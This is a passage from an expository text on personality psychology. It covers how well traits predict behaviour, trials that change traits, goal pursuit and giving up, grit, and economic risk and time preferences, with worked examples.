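Funder and Fleeson also disagree about how much consistency to expect. Funder thinks that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue at a government office. Fleeson writes that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. If the correlation is 0.40, Fleeson is right, unless the party is very small. Someone who talks more than average in one setting will fairly often do so in the other, but the most talkative person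 will usually be different.

### How measurement error changes correlations

A weak correlation can come from poor measurement rather than a weak relationship. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation that researchers observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and a behaviour is 0.40. If a questionnaire measures the trait with a reliability of 0.80 and a single laboratory task measures the behaviour with a reliability of 0.40, the observed correlation would be 0.40 × √(0.80 × 0.40), or about 0.23. Laboratory tasks that measure choices often have low reliability, so a small correlation with one doesn't necessarily mean that the trait is unimportant.

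Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing 0.23 by √0.32 to recover the 0.40. The result estimates how strongly the trait and the behaviour are correlated. It doesn't improve predictions, because an employer, for example, still has only the imperfect questionnaire.

When errors are related, the observed correlation can be too high instead. If Owen is feeling gloomy when he fills in a questionnaire about his diligence and rates how hard he has worked that day, his mood may lower both answers. This is a concern with some of the best evidence that traits predict everyday behaviour. Fleeson and Gallagher (2009), in *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation*, combined 15 studies containing over 20,000 reports of momentary behaviour. People's trait questionnaire scores correlated between 0.42 and 0.56 with their average behaviour, well above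 what one would expect for single acts. But the participants rated both their traits and their behaviour, and someone who thinks of himself as organised may overrate how organised he was that afternoon.

Other people's ratings agree only moderately with self-ratings. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, give correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 and describe trait questionnaires as measures of how people see themselves. Two kinds of self-report can also differ. In *Is a Trait Really the Mean of States?*, questionnaire scores correlated 0.39 to 0.64 with the average of people's momentary self-ratings, and the two predicted outcomes somewhat differently. *Personality Reported* treats a questionnaire as a task in which people attribute traits to themselves, and argues that the scores may be useful without directly measuring any regularity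 in behaviour. This is possible, but people presumably base their views of themselves partly on what they have seen themselves do. A more cautious conclusion is that self-reports probably exaggerate how well questionnaires predict acts that other people can observe.

### Strong and weak situations

Ruth and Owen approach their grant applications differently partly because nobody tells them when to start. If the funder demanded the budget by noon on Monday and disqualified anyone who missed the deadline, both would probably send it on time. Psychologists call this a strong situation, one that makes clear what people should do and gives them good reason to do it. A weak situation leaves the decision to them. Traits should predict behaviour better in weak situations, where people's behaviour differs more, because no trait can predict who does what if everyone does the same thing.

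Even a weak situation can give a trait no opportunity to show. Robert Tett and Dawn Burnett proposed in 2003 that people express a trait when something in the situation is relevant to it, which they called trait activation. If Ruth spends an afternoon alone with a spreadsheet, she can do as she likes, but we learn little about her agreeableness because there is nobody for her to be kind to. We learn more if a colleague asks her for help at five o'clock. If her contract obliges her to help, we again learn little, because the situation is relevant to agreeableness but too strong.

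Kyllonen and Kell describe a similar idea from economics, where Borghans, Duckworth, Heckman and ter Weel treat a single measurement of a trait as an imperfect proxy for the true trait. The measurement also reflects the person's other traits, the incentives and the context, so researchers can compare people fairly only if they give them all the same incentives and context. If Priya is paid £50 for a dull task and Sam is paid nothing, Priya may work harder for reasons that have nothing to do with conscientiousness. Kyllonen and Kell complain that psychologists often neglect this and then draw the wrong conclusions about how far a trait generalises.

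When a trait fails to predict behaviour, its defenders can also excuse the failure by saying that the situation was too strong or didn't activate the trait. Researchers can prevent this by rating the situations before they look at the behaviour, and predicting in which situations the trait and behaviour should correlate most strongly.

### Experiments that try to change traits

The ideal test of whether a trait causes behaviour would be to change the trait in some people but not others, then compare how the two groups behave.

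A state is easier to change than a trait. Fleeson and colleagues asked in 2002 whether acting extraverted makes people feel better. People reported more positive feelings when they acted more extraverted, both in everyday life and in an experiment that had them act extraverted or introverted in a fixed situation. Wilt, Noftle and colleagues then ran five studies, in natural and laboratory settings, to test whether extraverts are happier partly because they act extraverted more often. This work is relevant to how a trait could have effects, but an introvert who acts extraverted for a few minutes at a psychologist's request has not become an extravert, and the studies measured how people felt rather than what they chose.

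The largest body of evidence on changing traits comes from therapy. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) covered 207 studies that tracked trait measures during an intervention, mostly clinical treatment. Over an average of 24 weeks, the measures changed by about 0.37 standard deviations. Emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) changed most, followed by extraversion. Patients with anxiety disorders changed most and those in treatment for substance use changed least. The type of therapy made little difference. Roberts told Medical Xpress (2017) that about three months of treatment raised emotional stability by half as much as it normally rises over an adult's whole life.

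*Personality Change Through Arts Education* points out that most of these studies did not assign people to treatment at random. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish disappointing results. People tend to seek therapy when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Someone coming out of a depression will answer questions about worry differently, even if her long-term tendency to worry is the same. Roberts replies that about 50 of the studies followed people well beyond the end of treatment, and the changes seemed to last. His review also found similar increases in the true experiments. These findings make it less likely that a passing change of mood is the whole explanation.

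Randomised trials with healthy people are a better test. In *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) gave people a smartphone app called PEACH for three months. Participants chose a trait to change and twice a day talked to a chatbot that gave them small tasks, feedback and encouragement. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, a later study from the same project, the most popular aims were to become less prone to negative emotion, more conscientious and more extraverted. People who wanted to increase a trait changed by 0.52 standard deviations in self-ratings and 0.35 in ratings by friends, relatives or partners. Those who wanted to decrease one changed by 0.58 in self-ratings, but the 0.22 change in observers' ratings was not statistically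 significant.

The observers' ratings make it harder to argue that participants merely changed their answers, at least for the people trying to increase a trait. However, the control group got the app after one month, so the randomised comparison covers only the first of the three months of coaching. The changes that persisted three months later can't be compared with an untreated group.

Other trials suggest that the method matters. Hudson and Fraley's *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) describes two randomised experiments in which people who wanted to increase a trait tended to do so, in their self-ratings and in their daily behaviour. Training them to make specific plans for when and how they would act helped, but another intervention had no effect. Sam, for example, might plan to open an application form as soon as he finishes breakfast, instead of just intending to be more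 organised.

In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (2025), Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues ran eight weekly group sessions for adults aged 19 to 78. Besides questionnaires, they used a test of how quickly people associate themselves with certain characteristics, partly because people who want to change may simply report that they have. Emotional stability and extraversion both changed on the questionnaires, but only extraversion changed on the association test. Older and younger adults responded similarly. In a much smaller trial, *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* (2025), people with multiple sclerosis and healthy older adults used an app to set goals and track their progress, with coaching by phone or video. Their conscientiousness scores rose and those of the waiting group did not, but 16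 of the original 60 participants were missing by the end.

| Study | Size | Comparison group | Last measurement | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | 207 studies | Not random in most studies | Well after treatment in about 50 studies | Trait measures |
| Hudson and Fraley | Two experiments | Randomised | 16 weeks | Self-rated traits, daily behaviour |
| Stieger and colleagues | 1,523 people | Randomised, waited one month | Three months after the end | Ratings by self and observers |
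| Küchler and colleagues | 165 people | Randomised, but left out of this analysis | Twelve months after the end | Questionnaires, weekly self-ratings, association test |
| *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* | 60 people, 44 at the end | Randomised, waiting list | 12 weeks | Questionnaire |

None of these results shows what people later did when they faced a real choice, such as whether to keep working on a hard problem or take a smaller payment sooner. The findings on daily behaviour in Hudson and Fraley's experiments come closest. Kyllonen and Kell criticise research on personality change in general for dealing almost entirely with changes in how people rate themselves. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that people can change their trait scores on purpose, but much weaker evidence that the change alters their decisions.

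The direction of cause is also hard to establish. Juchem et al., in *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)*, found that when people in treatment used fewer substances, their neuroticism tended to fall and their conscientiousness to rise, though there were few studies. Becoming more conscientious may have helped them drink less. But someone who stops drinking may also start getting up on time and paying her rent, notice this, and describe herself as more conscientious.

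Coaching trials could better test whether a trait affects behaviour by measuring a task that the coaching never mentioned. If an app tells Sam every morning to list his job applications, and he later lists more of them, the instruction may have worked without changing any general trait. Researchers could instead coach one group on job applications and give a comparison group equally friendly coaching on something unrelated to conscientiousness, then check months later who returned a borrowed device on time. If the first group did better, especially those whose conscientiousness had risen most, that would be reasonable evidence that a broader trait had changed and was affecting behaviour.

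### Is a trait a cause or a summary?

Even this result would not show what had changed. In 2012 Angélique Cramer and colleagues proposed that a trait is a network of thoughts, feelings and behaviours that influence each other directly. Someone who enjoys company goes to more parties, meets more people there, becomes more confident with strangers, and so enjoys company more. These habits occur together, and we call the group "extraversion". On this view, "she goes to parties because she is extraverted" is circular, since going to parties is part of what "extraverted" means. Knowing that she is extraverted still helps predict whether she will go to a party, but the links between particular habits cause her to go.

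On the rival view, the habits go together because they share a cause, such as the sensitivity to reward in DeYoung's theory. If extraversion works this way, a change in the shared cause should affect all the habits, but persuading someone to go to parties should not by itself make her more assertive in meetings.

Correlations alone usually can't show which of these views is right, because a network of habits and a shared cause can produce very similar patterns in questionnaire data. Defenders of shared causes point out that traits have the same genetic structure in different countries, which DeYoung also uses as evidence against Fleeson's idea of accretion. It would be odd if people everywhere happened to acquire the same links. But some links may be much the same everywhere for ordinary reasons, as when people in both Germany and Japan meet others by going to parties.

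The two views are also compatible. A sensitivity to reward could make someone more likely to go to her first party, and what happens there could strengthen her other sociable habits. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, likewise count both the distribution of a person's states and the mechanisms behind it as parts of the trait. This sensibly allows a trait to be both a summary and a cause. But researchers still have to identify the mechanisms, and if one turned out to consist of many separate links, it would be close to what Cramer and colleagues proposed.

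Intervention studies could help by changing one habit at a time. If Sam learns only to plan his mornings, a network theory predicts that closely connected habits, such as finishing tasks, will change next, and more distant ones later or not at all. If conscientiousness depends mainly on a shared cause that the training leaves untouched, his other habits should change little. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (2022), a reanalysis of the PEACH trial, examines whether the narrower facets within a trait change in the same way as the trait as a whole. If the facets changed at different rates, that would count against the idea that the app acts on a single cause that controls them all. It wouldn't establish a network, because the chatbot's tasks might give people more practice at some facets than at others.

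## Choosing goals, persisting with them and giving them up

The coaching trials showed that people can change their trait scores, but researchers hardly looked at what participants then did about their goals. Most evidence on goals comes from simpler studies that measure people's traits and record which goals they choose, how hard they try, how well they do and when they stop. A trait that helps at one of these points may do harm at another.

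Suppose Ines is 18 and wants to become a doctor. She has to choose this goal over others, work for it through years of exams, and decide what to do if medical schools keep turning her down.

### Which goals people choose

In 2000 Brent Roberts and Richard Robins compared students' Big Five scores with the importance they gave to life goals such as wealth, marriage and political influence. The longest follow-up, Atherton et al. (2020), comes from the same project at the University of California, Berkeley, and uses data on 508 students who started there in 1992. The students filled in a Big Five questionnaire in their first week, after four years and again at about 40, and rated their goals seven times. About half of them (251) took part in the last round.

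The table gives the correlations between traits and goals at the start of college, leaving out those too small to distinguish from zero.

| Trait | Goals rated more important | Goals rated less important |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Having fun (0.63), family and relationships (0.49), political influence (0.39), money and career (0.23), helping others (0.17) | None |
| Agreeableness | Helping others (0.49), family and relationships (0.45) | Money and career (−0.19), artistic goals (−0.16), political influence (−0.15) |
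| Conscientiousness | Family and relationships (0.23), money and career (0.20) | Artistic goals (−0.13) |
| Openness | Artistic goals (0.58), having fun (0.35), helping others (0.23) | Money and career (−0.33), religious goals (−0.24), family and relationships (−0.15) |
| Neuroticism | None | None |

The correlation of 0.58 between students' openness and their artistic goals is large for this field. About 70 of every 100 students above the median for openness would also be above the median for artistic goals. But the correlation is this high partly because the openness questionnaire asks people whether poetry and art move them.

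Medicine offers both a chance to help people and a good salary, so Ines's traits may predict why she wants to be a doctor better than whether she does. She probably cares more about the patients if she is agreeable, and the salary may matter more to her if she is low in openness.

Neuroticism was not associated with any of the goals. Nadia and Tom, the job applicants who differed only in neuroticism, would probably start out wanting much the same things from life. If the trait affects their goals, it does so later, when something goes wrong.

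Life goals were nearly as stable as traits. Between the ages of 18 and 40, the average correlation between first and last scores was 0.55 for the five traits and 0.49 for the seven kinds of goal. Goals about money and career were the least stable, at 0.36. Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins (2004), in *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood*, had found that students kept much the same rank order on their goals through college but rated most of them as less important over time. Atherton et al. found that this decline continued into midlife. By 40, people have achieved some goals and run out of time for others, so they may be concentrating on those that remain.

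It is harder to say whether traits cause people to choose their goals. When people's conscientiousness rose more than average, the importance they attached to family also tended to rise relative to other people's (the two changes correlated at 0.53), as did the importance they attached to money and career (0.23). If conscientiousness produced these goals, one might expect students who were already conscientious at 18 to move towards them afterwards, but conscientiousness at 18 did not predict later changes in any of the goals. An event such as having a child could also make someone both more organised and keener on family life. The project measured traits only once between the first week of college and the age of 40, so it can't show whether traits or goals changed first.

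### Motivation and results

Once Ines has chosen medicine, her traits could affect how much she expects of herself. In 2002 Timothy Judge and Remus Ilies combined 150 correlations from 65 studies between personality traits and what they called performance motivation. This covered how ambitious people's goals were, whether they expected effort to pay off, and how confident they were that they could do the task. Neuroticism had the strongest average correlation with motivation, at −0.31, followed by conscientiousness at 0.24.

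Two of these three measures assess beliefs about the chance of success. Someone high in neuroticism may score low on them because she expects to fail, even if she wants to succeed as much as anyone. The overlap between questionnaires is also a problem. A widely used measure of conscientiousness includes questions about whether people have clear goals and work towards them, so a correlation with goal setting is to be expected.

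Performance is less open to this objection, since teachers and employers can judge it. *Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2022) combined 54 meta-analyses covering about 555,000 people. The correlation with performance was 0.19 for conscientiousness, 0.13 for openness, 0.10 for both extraversion and agreeableness, and −0.12 for neuroticism.

These averages hide large differences between school and work. Conscientiousness correlated 0.28 with academic performance and 0.20 with job performance. Extraversion had almost no correlation with academic performance (−0.01) but correlated 0.14 with job performance, perhaps because jobs more often involve talking to people. Neuroticism correlated −0.03 with academic performance and −0.15 with job performance. So Nadia may expect a lower exam mark than Tom expects, but get about the same mark as he does. Perhaps worrying makes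 her revise more, which offsets any harm from her pessimism. Or perhaps the questionnaires on neuroticism and motivation both pick up a gloomy view of oneself that has little effect on exam results.

PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality* (2022) reports that independent teams got very similar results when they examined the same associations in separate meta-analyses, so we can be fairly confident about the size of the correlations. But Zell and Lesick warn that performing well could also change someone's personality, and that a third factor, such as family background, could explain both personality and performance.

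Which traits help also depends on what someone is trying to achieve. *Mapping domains of life success* (Wilmot, Wiernik and Ones, 2025) reviewed 111 meta-analyses with more than 2.25 million participants and 206 outcomes. It distinguished between having generally favourable scores on all five traits and having a particular combination of higher and lower scores. The combination proved vital, and different combinations went with different kinds of success. The paper sorted these into ten clusters, including leadership, ingenuity, balance and support for others. If Ines became a surgeon and then ran the hospital, the traits that helped her succeed as a surgeon might be less useful in running it.

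*Examining the Role of Personality Profiles in Personal Goal Pursuit* (Thorne, Milyavskaya and Sullivan-Royston, 2025) tested whether personality types predicted people's progress on their own goals after one and three months. The types predicted progress no better than separate trait scores did, and most of their predictive power seemed to come from neuroticism. This is compatible with the results of Wilmot, Wiernik and Ones. A certain mix of traits may suit a certain goal, but it doesn't follow that researchers should sort people into types, because knowing someone's type may add nothing once we know their score on each trait.

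### Why good results are not the same as successful pursuit

*What Constitutes Successful Goal Pursuit* (Smyth, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes two students who both get 80 per cent. One wanted 80 and the other wanted 90, so only the first achieved her goal. A study that measured success by grades would treat them as equally successful. It would also miss the success of a third student, who decided halfway through the year to spend more time with his sick father and got the 65 per cent he was aiming for.

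This matters especially for conscientiousness. If conscientious people set themselves harder goals, they could get better grades than others and still miss their own goals just as often.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by asking people how much progress they think they have made. Smyth and colleagues checked such answers against grades and body weight in four sets of data covering 351 people. The self-ratings and the objective measures shared between 5 and 39 per cent of their variance, less than one would expect if they measured the same thing. In one group of students, progress ratings given about a month into the study correlated 0.34 with how close the students later came to their target grades. Ratings given three weeks earlier showed essentially no correlation (0.03). Agreement was better among people trying to lose weight who received reminders of their goal and put stickers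 about it around their homes, perhaps because they tracked their progress more carefully.

Nadia's mood might also make her rate her progress as poor after a week in which she did as much as Tom, so studies that rely on self-rated progress may exaggerate the harm that neuroticism does. But ratings can reflect progress that the scales don't show, such as when someone has started exercising but hasn't lost any weight yet. People also care how well they are doing in their own judgment. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being*, which combined 85 studies, reports a correlation of 0.43 between successful goal pursuit and well-being. The correlation was higher when success was defined as making progress than when it was defined as reaching the goal.

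This may be a good thing, because people often don't reach their goals. Of the 275 people in Smyth and colleagues' weight-loss data, only 14 lost as much as they had planned. Some of the others might have done better to keep trying and some to stop, but we can't tell which from their final weights.

### A rule for stopping

Suppose that medical schools have rejected Ines twice. She can spend another year preparing for the entrance exam or drop the idea. A simple rule tells her to continue if

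chance of success × value of success > remaining cost

All three quantities describe the future, and value and cost have to be in the same units. Suppose becoming a doctor is worth 100 to Ines, she has a 0.3 chance of getting in, and another year would cost her 40 in money, effort and other things she could have done. Trying again is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than 40, so she should stop. If she thought her chance was 0.5, trying again would be worth 50 and she should continue.

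The rule doesn't include the two years Ines has already spent. Economists call time or money that no decision can recover a sunk cost. The past years can still matter indirectly. What she learned may have made another year of study easier, while two rejections are evidence that her chance is low. But once she has taken account of this, it makes no difference whether she has spent two years or ten.

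People often find it hard to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer described an experiment in which randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets received an unexpected discount. Buyers who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who got the discount, although they all held the same ticket. Science News Explores' *Sometimes the best way to reach a goal may be to quit* describes studies in which birds and rodents tended to stay with one task when switching would have brought more reward. The theatre experiment is better evidence about sunk costs, because an animal could stay with a task for other reasons, such as not having learned that the other task brings more reward.

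The rule also assumes that Ines must commit to the whole cost now. Suppose instead that she could spend 10 on a preparatory course that would tell her for certain whether she would get in, and then pay the other 30 only if the news was good. The value of taking the course is

0.3 × (100 − 30) − 10 = 11

She should take the course, even though committing to the full year would be a mistake. People who persist despite apparently poor odds may have noticed that they can stop later. This approach only works if they do stop when they get bad news.

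### Three ways a trait could keep someone going

If one person continues where another stops, they could differ in any of the three quantities in the rule. Each row of the table below changes just one of Ines's original figures.

| What differs | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 100 = 30, against 40 | Stop |
| She believes her chance is 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50, against 40 | Continue |
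| She values success at 140, because she hates leaving things unfinished | 0.3 × 140 = 42, against 40 | Continue |
| The remaining work feels like 25, because studying doesn't bother her | 0.3 × 100 = 30, against 25 | Continue |

The last three cases look the same from outside, and all three would probably count as persistence on a questionnaire. But different things would make her stop. In the first, accurate information about her chances should change her mind. In the second, it might help to find a stopping point she could count as finishing, such as the end of the preparatory course. In the third, she may have no reason to change, since the work really is easier for her.

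There is good evidence that beliefs change as people succeed or fail. *How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald et al., 2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The further their performance was from the goal, the more they revised it, with a correlation of 0.51. Confidence in their own ability was the main link between performance and goal revision. A trait could therefore affect persistence by changing how much confidence someone loses after a failure. If the same rejection lowers Nadia's estimate of her chances from 0.5 to 0.2 and Tom's from 0.5 to 0.4, they could both follow the rule and make different decisions.

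To separate the three routes, researchers could first remove differences in belief by giving participants a dull task and then having a computer decide at random, with odds everyone knows, whether they win a prize. If conscientious people persist longer than others on ordinary tasks but not on this one, they were probably more optimistic on the ordinary tasks. This optimism could be justified if their extra effort makes them more likely to succeed, so researchers should also compare people's estimates of their chances with how often they succeed.

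Value and cost are harder to separate. Suppose finishing gives someone a bonus f on top of the prize V, and that she feels each unit of cost C as k units. With known odds p, she continues if p × (V + f) > k × C, which means that the smallest prize she will accept is

k × C / p − f

Two people could both accept a smaller prize than the rule suggests, but for different reasons. Leah likes finishing things (f = 20, k = 1), while Max finds work easy (f = 0, k = 0.75). If the chance of success is 0.5 and the task costs 40, both will accept no less than 60, so an experiment with one task could not tell them apart. If the task costs 80, Leah will want at least 140 and Max at least 120. Researchers could estimate f and k for each person by varying the cost and finding the smallest prize that person accepts. They could then see which of the two correlates with conscientiousness.

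A person showing a sunk-cost effect would place extra value on finishing, and that extra value would grow with the amount already spent. Researchers could test for this by varying the earlier spending at random, as Arkes and Blumer did.

### Conscientiousness, grit and stubbornness

Grit is narrower than conscientiousness, since someone can be conscientious by being tidy and following rules without staying with any goal for long. Angela Duckworth, who made the idea of grit famous, defines it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and her questionnaire measures both. Perseverance means continuing to work hard after setbacks, and passion means keeping the same interests for years.

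Stubbornness is a useful word for persistence that doesn't respond to evidence. Ruth and a stubborn colleague might each spend three months on a grant application to the same funder. If the funder then announces that it will no longer support their subject, Ruth looks for another funder, while her colleague applies anyway. So researchers can't distinguish grit from stubbornness by watching people while things are going well. They would have to make the goal less attainable partway through and see who changes course.

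Duckworth's best-known evidence comes from cadets at West Point, the US military academy. In a 2019 study of more than 11,000 cadets, she and her colleagues found that grit predicted who would complete the gruelling first summer of training, while tests of mental ability were better at predicting grades. This makes sense if completing the summer depends mostly on not quitting.

In *Much Ado About Grit* (2017), Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms combined 88 samples totalling nearly 67,000 people and found that grit correlated 0.84 with conscientiousness, after correcting for measurement error. Two questionnaires for the same trait could easily correlate that strongly. Grit's correlation with academic performance was about 0.18, no higher than one would expect from conscientiousness. Credé has also pointed out that the West Point effect looks smaller when expressed in percentages.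 In the earlier research, about 95 per cent of all cadets completed the summer, compared with about 98 per cent of the grittiest.

Perseverance, one half of the grit questionnaire, predicted academic performance better than the other half, consistency of interests, and still helped to predict it when Credé and colleagues took conscientiousness into account. Perseverance therefore seems worth measuring, but there is little reason to think that grit as a whole is a new trait. The weak results for consistency of interests make sense if people sometimes do well by changing course. For example, a student who gives up physics for chemistry may score lower on the questionnaire but get a better degree.

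### When persistence costs more than it returns

In *When the Going Gets Tough* (2015), Gale Lucas and colleagues tested whether gritty people persist when doing so leaves them worse off. Given sets of problems to solve, grittier people were more willing to keep working on individual problems at the risk of not completing the set. In a game they were losing, grittier participants tried harder and were less likely to quit, even when continuing could cost them money.

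The grittier participants also felt more positive about the game and expected to do better in it, which helped to explain statistically why they stayed. This is some evidence for the belief route. If their expectations were too high, they may have been misjudging the odds more than ignoring them. But people who have decided to continue may talk themselves into optimism, which the study can't rule out. The stakes were also much lower than in a choice like Ines's.

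Conscientious people may also be slower to change their methods. Jeffrey LePine, Jason Colquitt and Amir Erez (2000) had 73 students make a long series of decisions on a computer, and changed the rules for a correct decision partway through without telling them. After the change, people high in conscientiousness made worse decisions than others, while those high in openness made better ones. The harm came from the side of conscientiousness that involves order, duty and caution, not the side that involves striving and self-discipline.

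A sample of 73 is small, and the finding surprised the researchers, so it needed repeating. In 2003, LePine found a similar pattern in teams whose communications broke down in the middle of a task. Teams adapted better if their members were high in striving for achievement and low in dependability. This is encouraging, but the two studies had the same lead researcher and similar tasks. The results suggest that Priya could work hard and still give up a useless method quickly, whereas someone who is merely orderly might keep using it because it was in the instructions.

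Caring a lot about achievement could also make failure more painful. Christopher Boyce, Alex Wood and Gordon Brown (2010) followed 9,570 people for four years in a German survey and looked at those who lost their jobs. After three years without work, life satisfaction had fallen more than twice as far among people high in conscientiousness as among those low in it. The study didn't measure how long people kept looking for work. Conscientious people may have suffered more because they wouldn't give up the goal of getting a job, because they blamed themselves, or because work had mattered more to them.

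The result may not be reliable either. Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Richard Lucas (2012) looked for such effects in a British household survey and did not find good evidence that traits changed how people reacted or adapted to major life events, including unemployment. The claim that conscientiousness makes unemployment worse is probably the least certain of the three. The evidence from games and changed rules is more direct, although it comes from laboratory tasks, mostly with small groups.

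### Letting go and starting again

Carsten Wrosch and colleagues divide giving up into two abilities. Goal disengagement means withdrawing both effort and commitment from a goal one can't reach. Goal re-engagement means finding another goal and starting to pursue it. If Ines stops studying but still checks the admissions page every week, she has withdrawn effort but not commitment. To re-engage, she could look for another way to care for patients, such as nursing, settle for a reduced version of the original goal, or take up something unrelated, such as opening a bakery.

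*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell et al., 2025) combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulties. It covered flexibility, a general readiness to adapt one's goals or methods to circumstances, as well as disengagement and re-engagement. Most of the studies used questionnaires that ask people how easily they do these things.

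Traits seemed to have little to do with whether people gave up their goals. The review groups together helpful and neutral traits, such as grit and openness, which collectively correlated only −0.05 with disengagement, a figure indistinguishable from zero. The same group correlated 0.22 with re-engagement and 0.23 with flexibility. Harmful traits, such as those involved in personality disorders, correlated −0.29 with flexibility. Someone's traits may therefore predict whether she will give up medicine less well than whether she will find something else to do afterwards.

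Some traits may still affect disengagement. Results varied greatly between studies, and grouping such different traits together could hide opposite effects. If gritty people found it harder to give up a goal and open people found it easier, the average effect could be close to zero.

People's experience with a particular goal mattered more. They were more likely to disengage if they had received feedback that the goal didn't suit them (0.45, though from only three results) or were in an "action crisis", torn between continuing and quitting (0.36, from seven). Other research cited by Riddell and colleagues found that people have more trouble giving up goals they pursue out of interest or because the goals fit their idea of themselves. If Ines applied to medical school mainly to please her parents, she will probably find it easier to stop.

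Disengagement and re-engagement also correlated with different outcomes. People who disengaged more easily had slightly less distress (−0.12), including less stress and anxiety, but no greater well-being (−0.03). Re-engagement correlated 0.26 with well-being. Giving up a goal may therefore slightly reduce distress, but people seem to need another goal before they feel much better. People who disengaged easily also had somewhat worse physical and social functioning (0.16). Either could cause the other, because a serious illness forces people to give up things they wanted to do.

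In the three results available, flexibility had a small positive correlation with persistence (0.09), so flexible people didn't persist less. People who readily change their methods may be able to keep the same larger goal for longer. Ines, for example, would be doing this if she became a nurse because she still wanted to look after patients.

Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality. Only about 36 per cent of the studies were experiments or followed people over time, although their main results were largely similar to those of the full set. There were also signs that researchers had published positive findings more often than negative ones.

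Riddell told Curtin University that the next step is to find out when people should stick with a goal or change course. Questionnaires about giving up can't settle this, because they measure how easily people let go, not whether they were right to. The economist Steven Levitt came closer to an answer in a study published in 2021. People who couldn't decide whether to make a major change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, tossed a virtual coin on his website. Those whose toss came up for change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier than those whose toss came up against it. This suggests that people in doubt tend to quit too late. But everyone in the study was undecided enough to seek out a coin toss, so the result may not apply to people who are sure they want to continue.

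## Choosing under risk and delay

The stopping rule valued a 0.3 chance of something worth 100 to Ines at 30, regardless of how much she dislikes gambling or how many years she would have to wait. Someone else with the same chances and hopes might refuse the gamble, or take a job that pays now. Economists describe such differences with preference parameters, which they usually measure by offering people choices between sums of money. These parameters could be personality traits under another name. Someone who turns down every gamble sounds neurotic, and someone who will wait a year for a slightly larger payment sounds conscientious.

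### Utility curvature

Suppose Ruth can either toss a coin for £100 or take a smaller sum for certain. In the standard economic model, she picks the option with the higher expected utility, where utility is how much a sum of money is worth to her. A simple version of the model gives x pounds a utility of x^θ. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100^θ, and the certain sum she would like equally well is

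100 × 0.5^(1/θ)

If θ is 0.5, this comes to £25. Each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before, so £100 is only twice as good as £25. If θ is 1, every pound is worth the same and she would swap the toss for £50. If θ is 1.5, each extra pound is worth more than the last, and she would need £63 to give up the toss. Economists call the shape of this function its curvature, and in this model it alone determines a person's attitude to risk.

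*Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* reports an average θ of 0.68 for gains, which would make the toss worth £36. For losses, participants were roughly risk-neutral on average. So we may not be able to predict how cautious someone is about losing money from how cautious they are about winning it.

*The Relationship between Economic Preferences and Psychological Personality Measures* (Becker, Deckers and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that measured attitudes to risk among students at the University of Bonn. In each row of a list, students chose between a 50 per cent chance of 1,000 points and a certain number of points, which rose from almost nothing in the first row to almost 1,000 in the last. A student who switched to the certain option at 360 points would have a θ of about 0.68. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen row,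 so students had a reason to take every row seriously. But in the first list, 16 per cent of students switched back and forth between the options, which no single value of θ can explain.

Such lists are artificial, but people choosing from them know the odds, which makes their choices easier to interpret than everyday behaviour. Becker and colleagues give the example of someone who buys risky shares and doesn't wear a seat belt. That person may like risk, or may think shares and driving are safer than they are.

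### Discounting

A common formula for delay gives a sum A that arrives in D days a present value of

A / (1 + kD)

where k is the person's discount rate. If k is 0.01 per day, £100 in 30 days is worth 100 / 1.3, or £77, now. If k is 0.05, it is worth 100 / 2.5, or £40. The Bonn students also chose between a fixed sum today and a sum in 12 months that grew by 2.5 per cent from row to row. The researchers posted both kinds of payment, so nobody had to take the earlier one just because they trusted it more.

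Under this formula, people can change their minds as a reward gets closer. Suppose Max has a k of 0.05 and can have £60 today or £100 in 30 days. The £100 is worth only £40 to him now, so he takes the £60. If both payments were 60 days further off, the £60 would be worth £15 to him and the £100 about £18, so he would plan to wait. Two months later he would abandon that plan and take the £60. This reversal can't happen if people discount by the same percentage for every day of delay, which is the simpler assumption in many economic models.

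Risk and delay are also harder to separate than the two formulas suggest. Suppose Max likes £40 now and £100 in 30 days equally well. If every pound is worth the same to him, his k is 0.05. But if his θ is 0.5, £40 has 63 per cent of the utility of £100, and his k is only about 0.02. Researchers who ignored curvature would think him much more impatient than he is. Dawson and Johnson (2026) write in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* that measuring risk and time preferences together gives more plausible discount rates.

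### Are preference parameters personality traits?

A trait describes what someone tends to do, while a preference parameter helps explain why, along with their beliefs, their budget and the prices they face. Saving regularly could raise Priya's conscientiousness score whether she is patient or afraid of losing her job, but the discount rate k reflects only her patience. Even if Max's k is stable and general enough to count as a trait, it could be one the Big Five leave out.

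The correlations below come from two samples in which people made paid choices and two in which they rated themselves without payment. The first three samples are from Becker and colleagues, and the fourth, which is British, is from Dawson and Johnson. A positive correlation means that people higher in the trait took more risks or were more patient.

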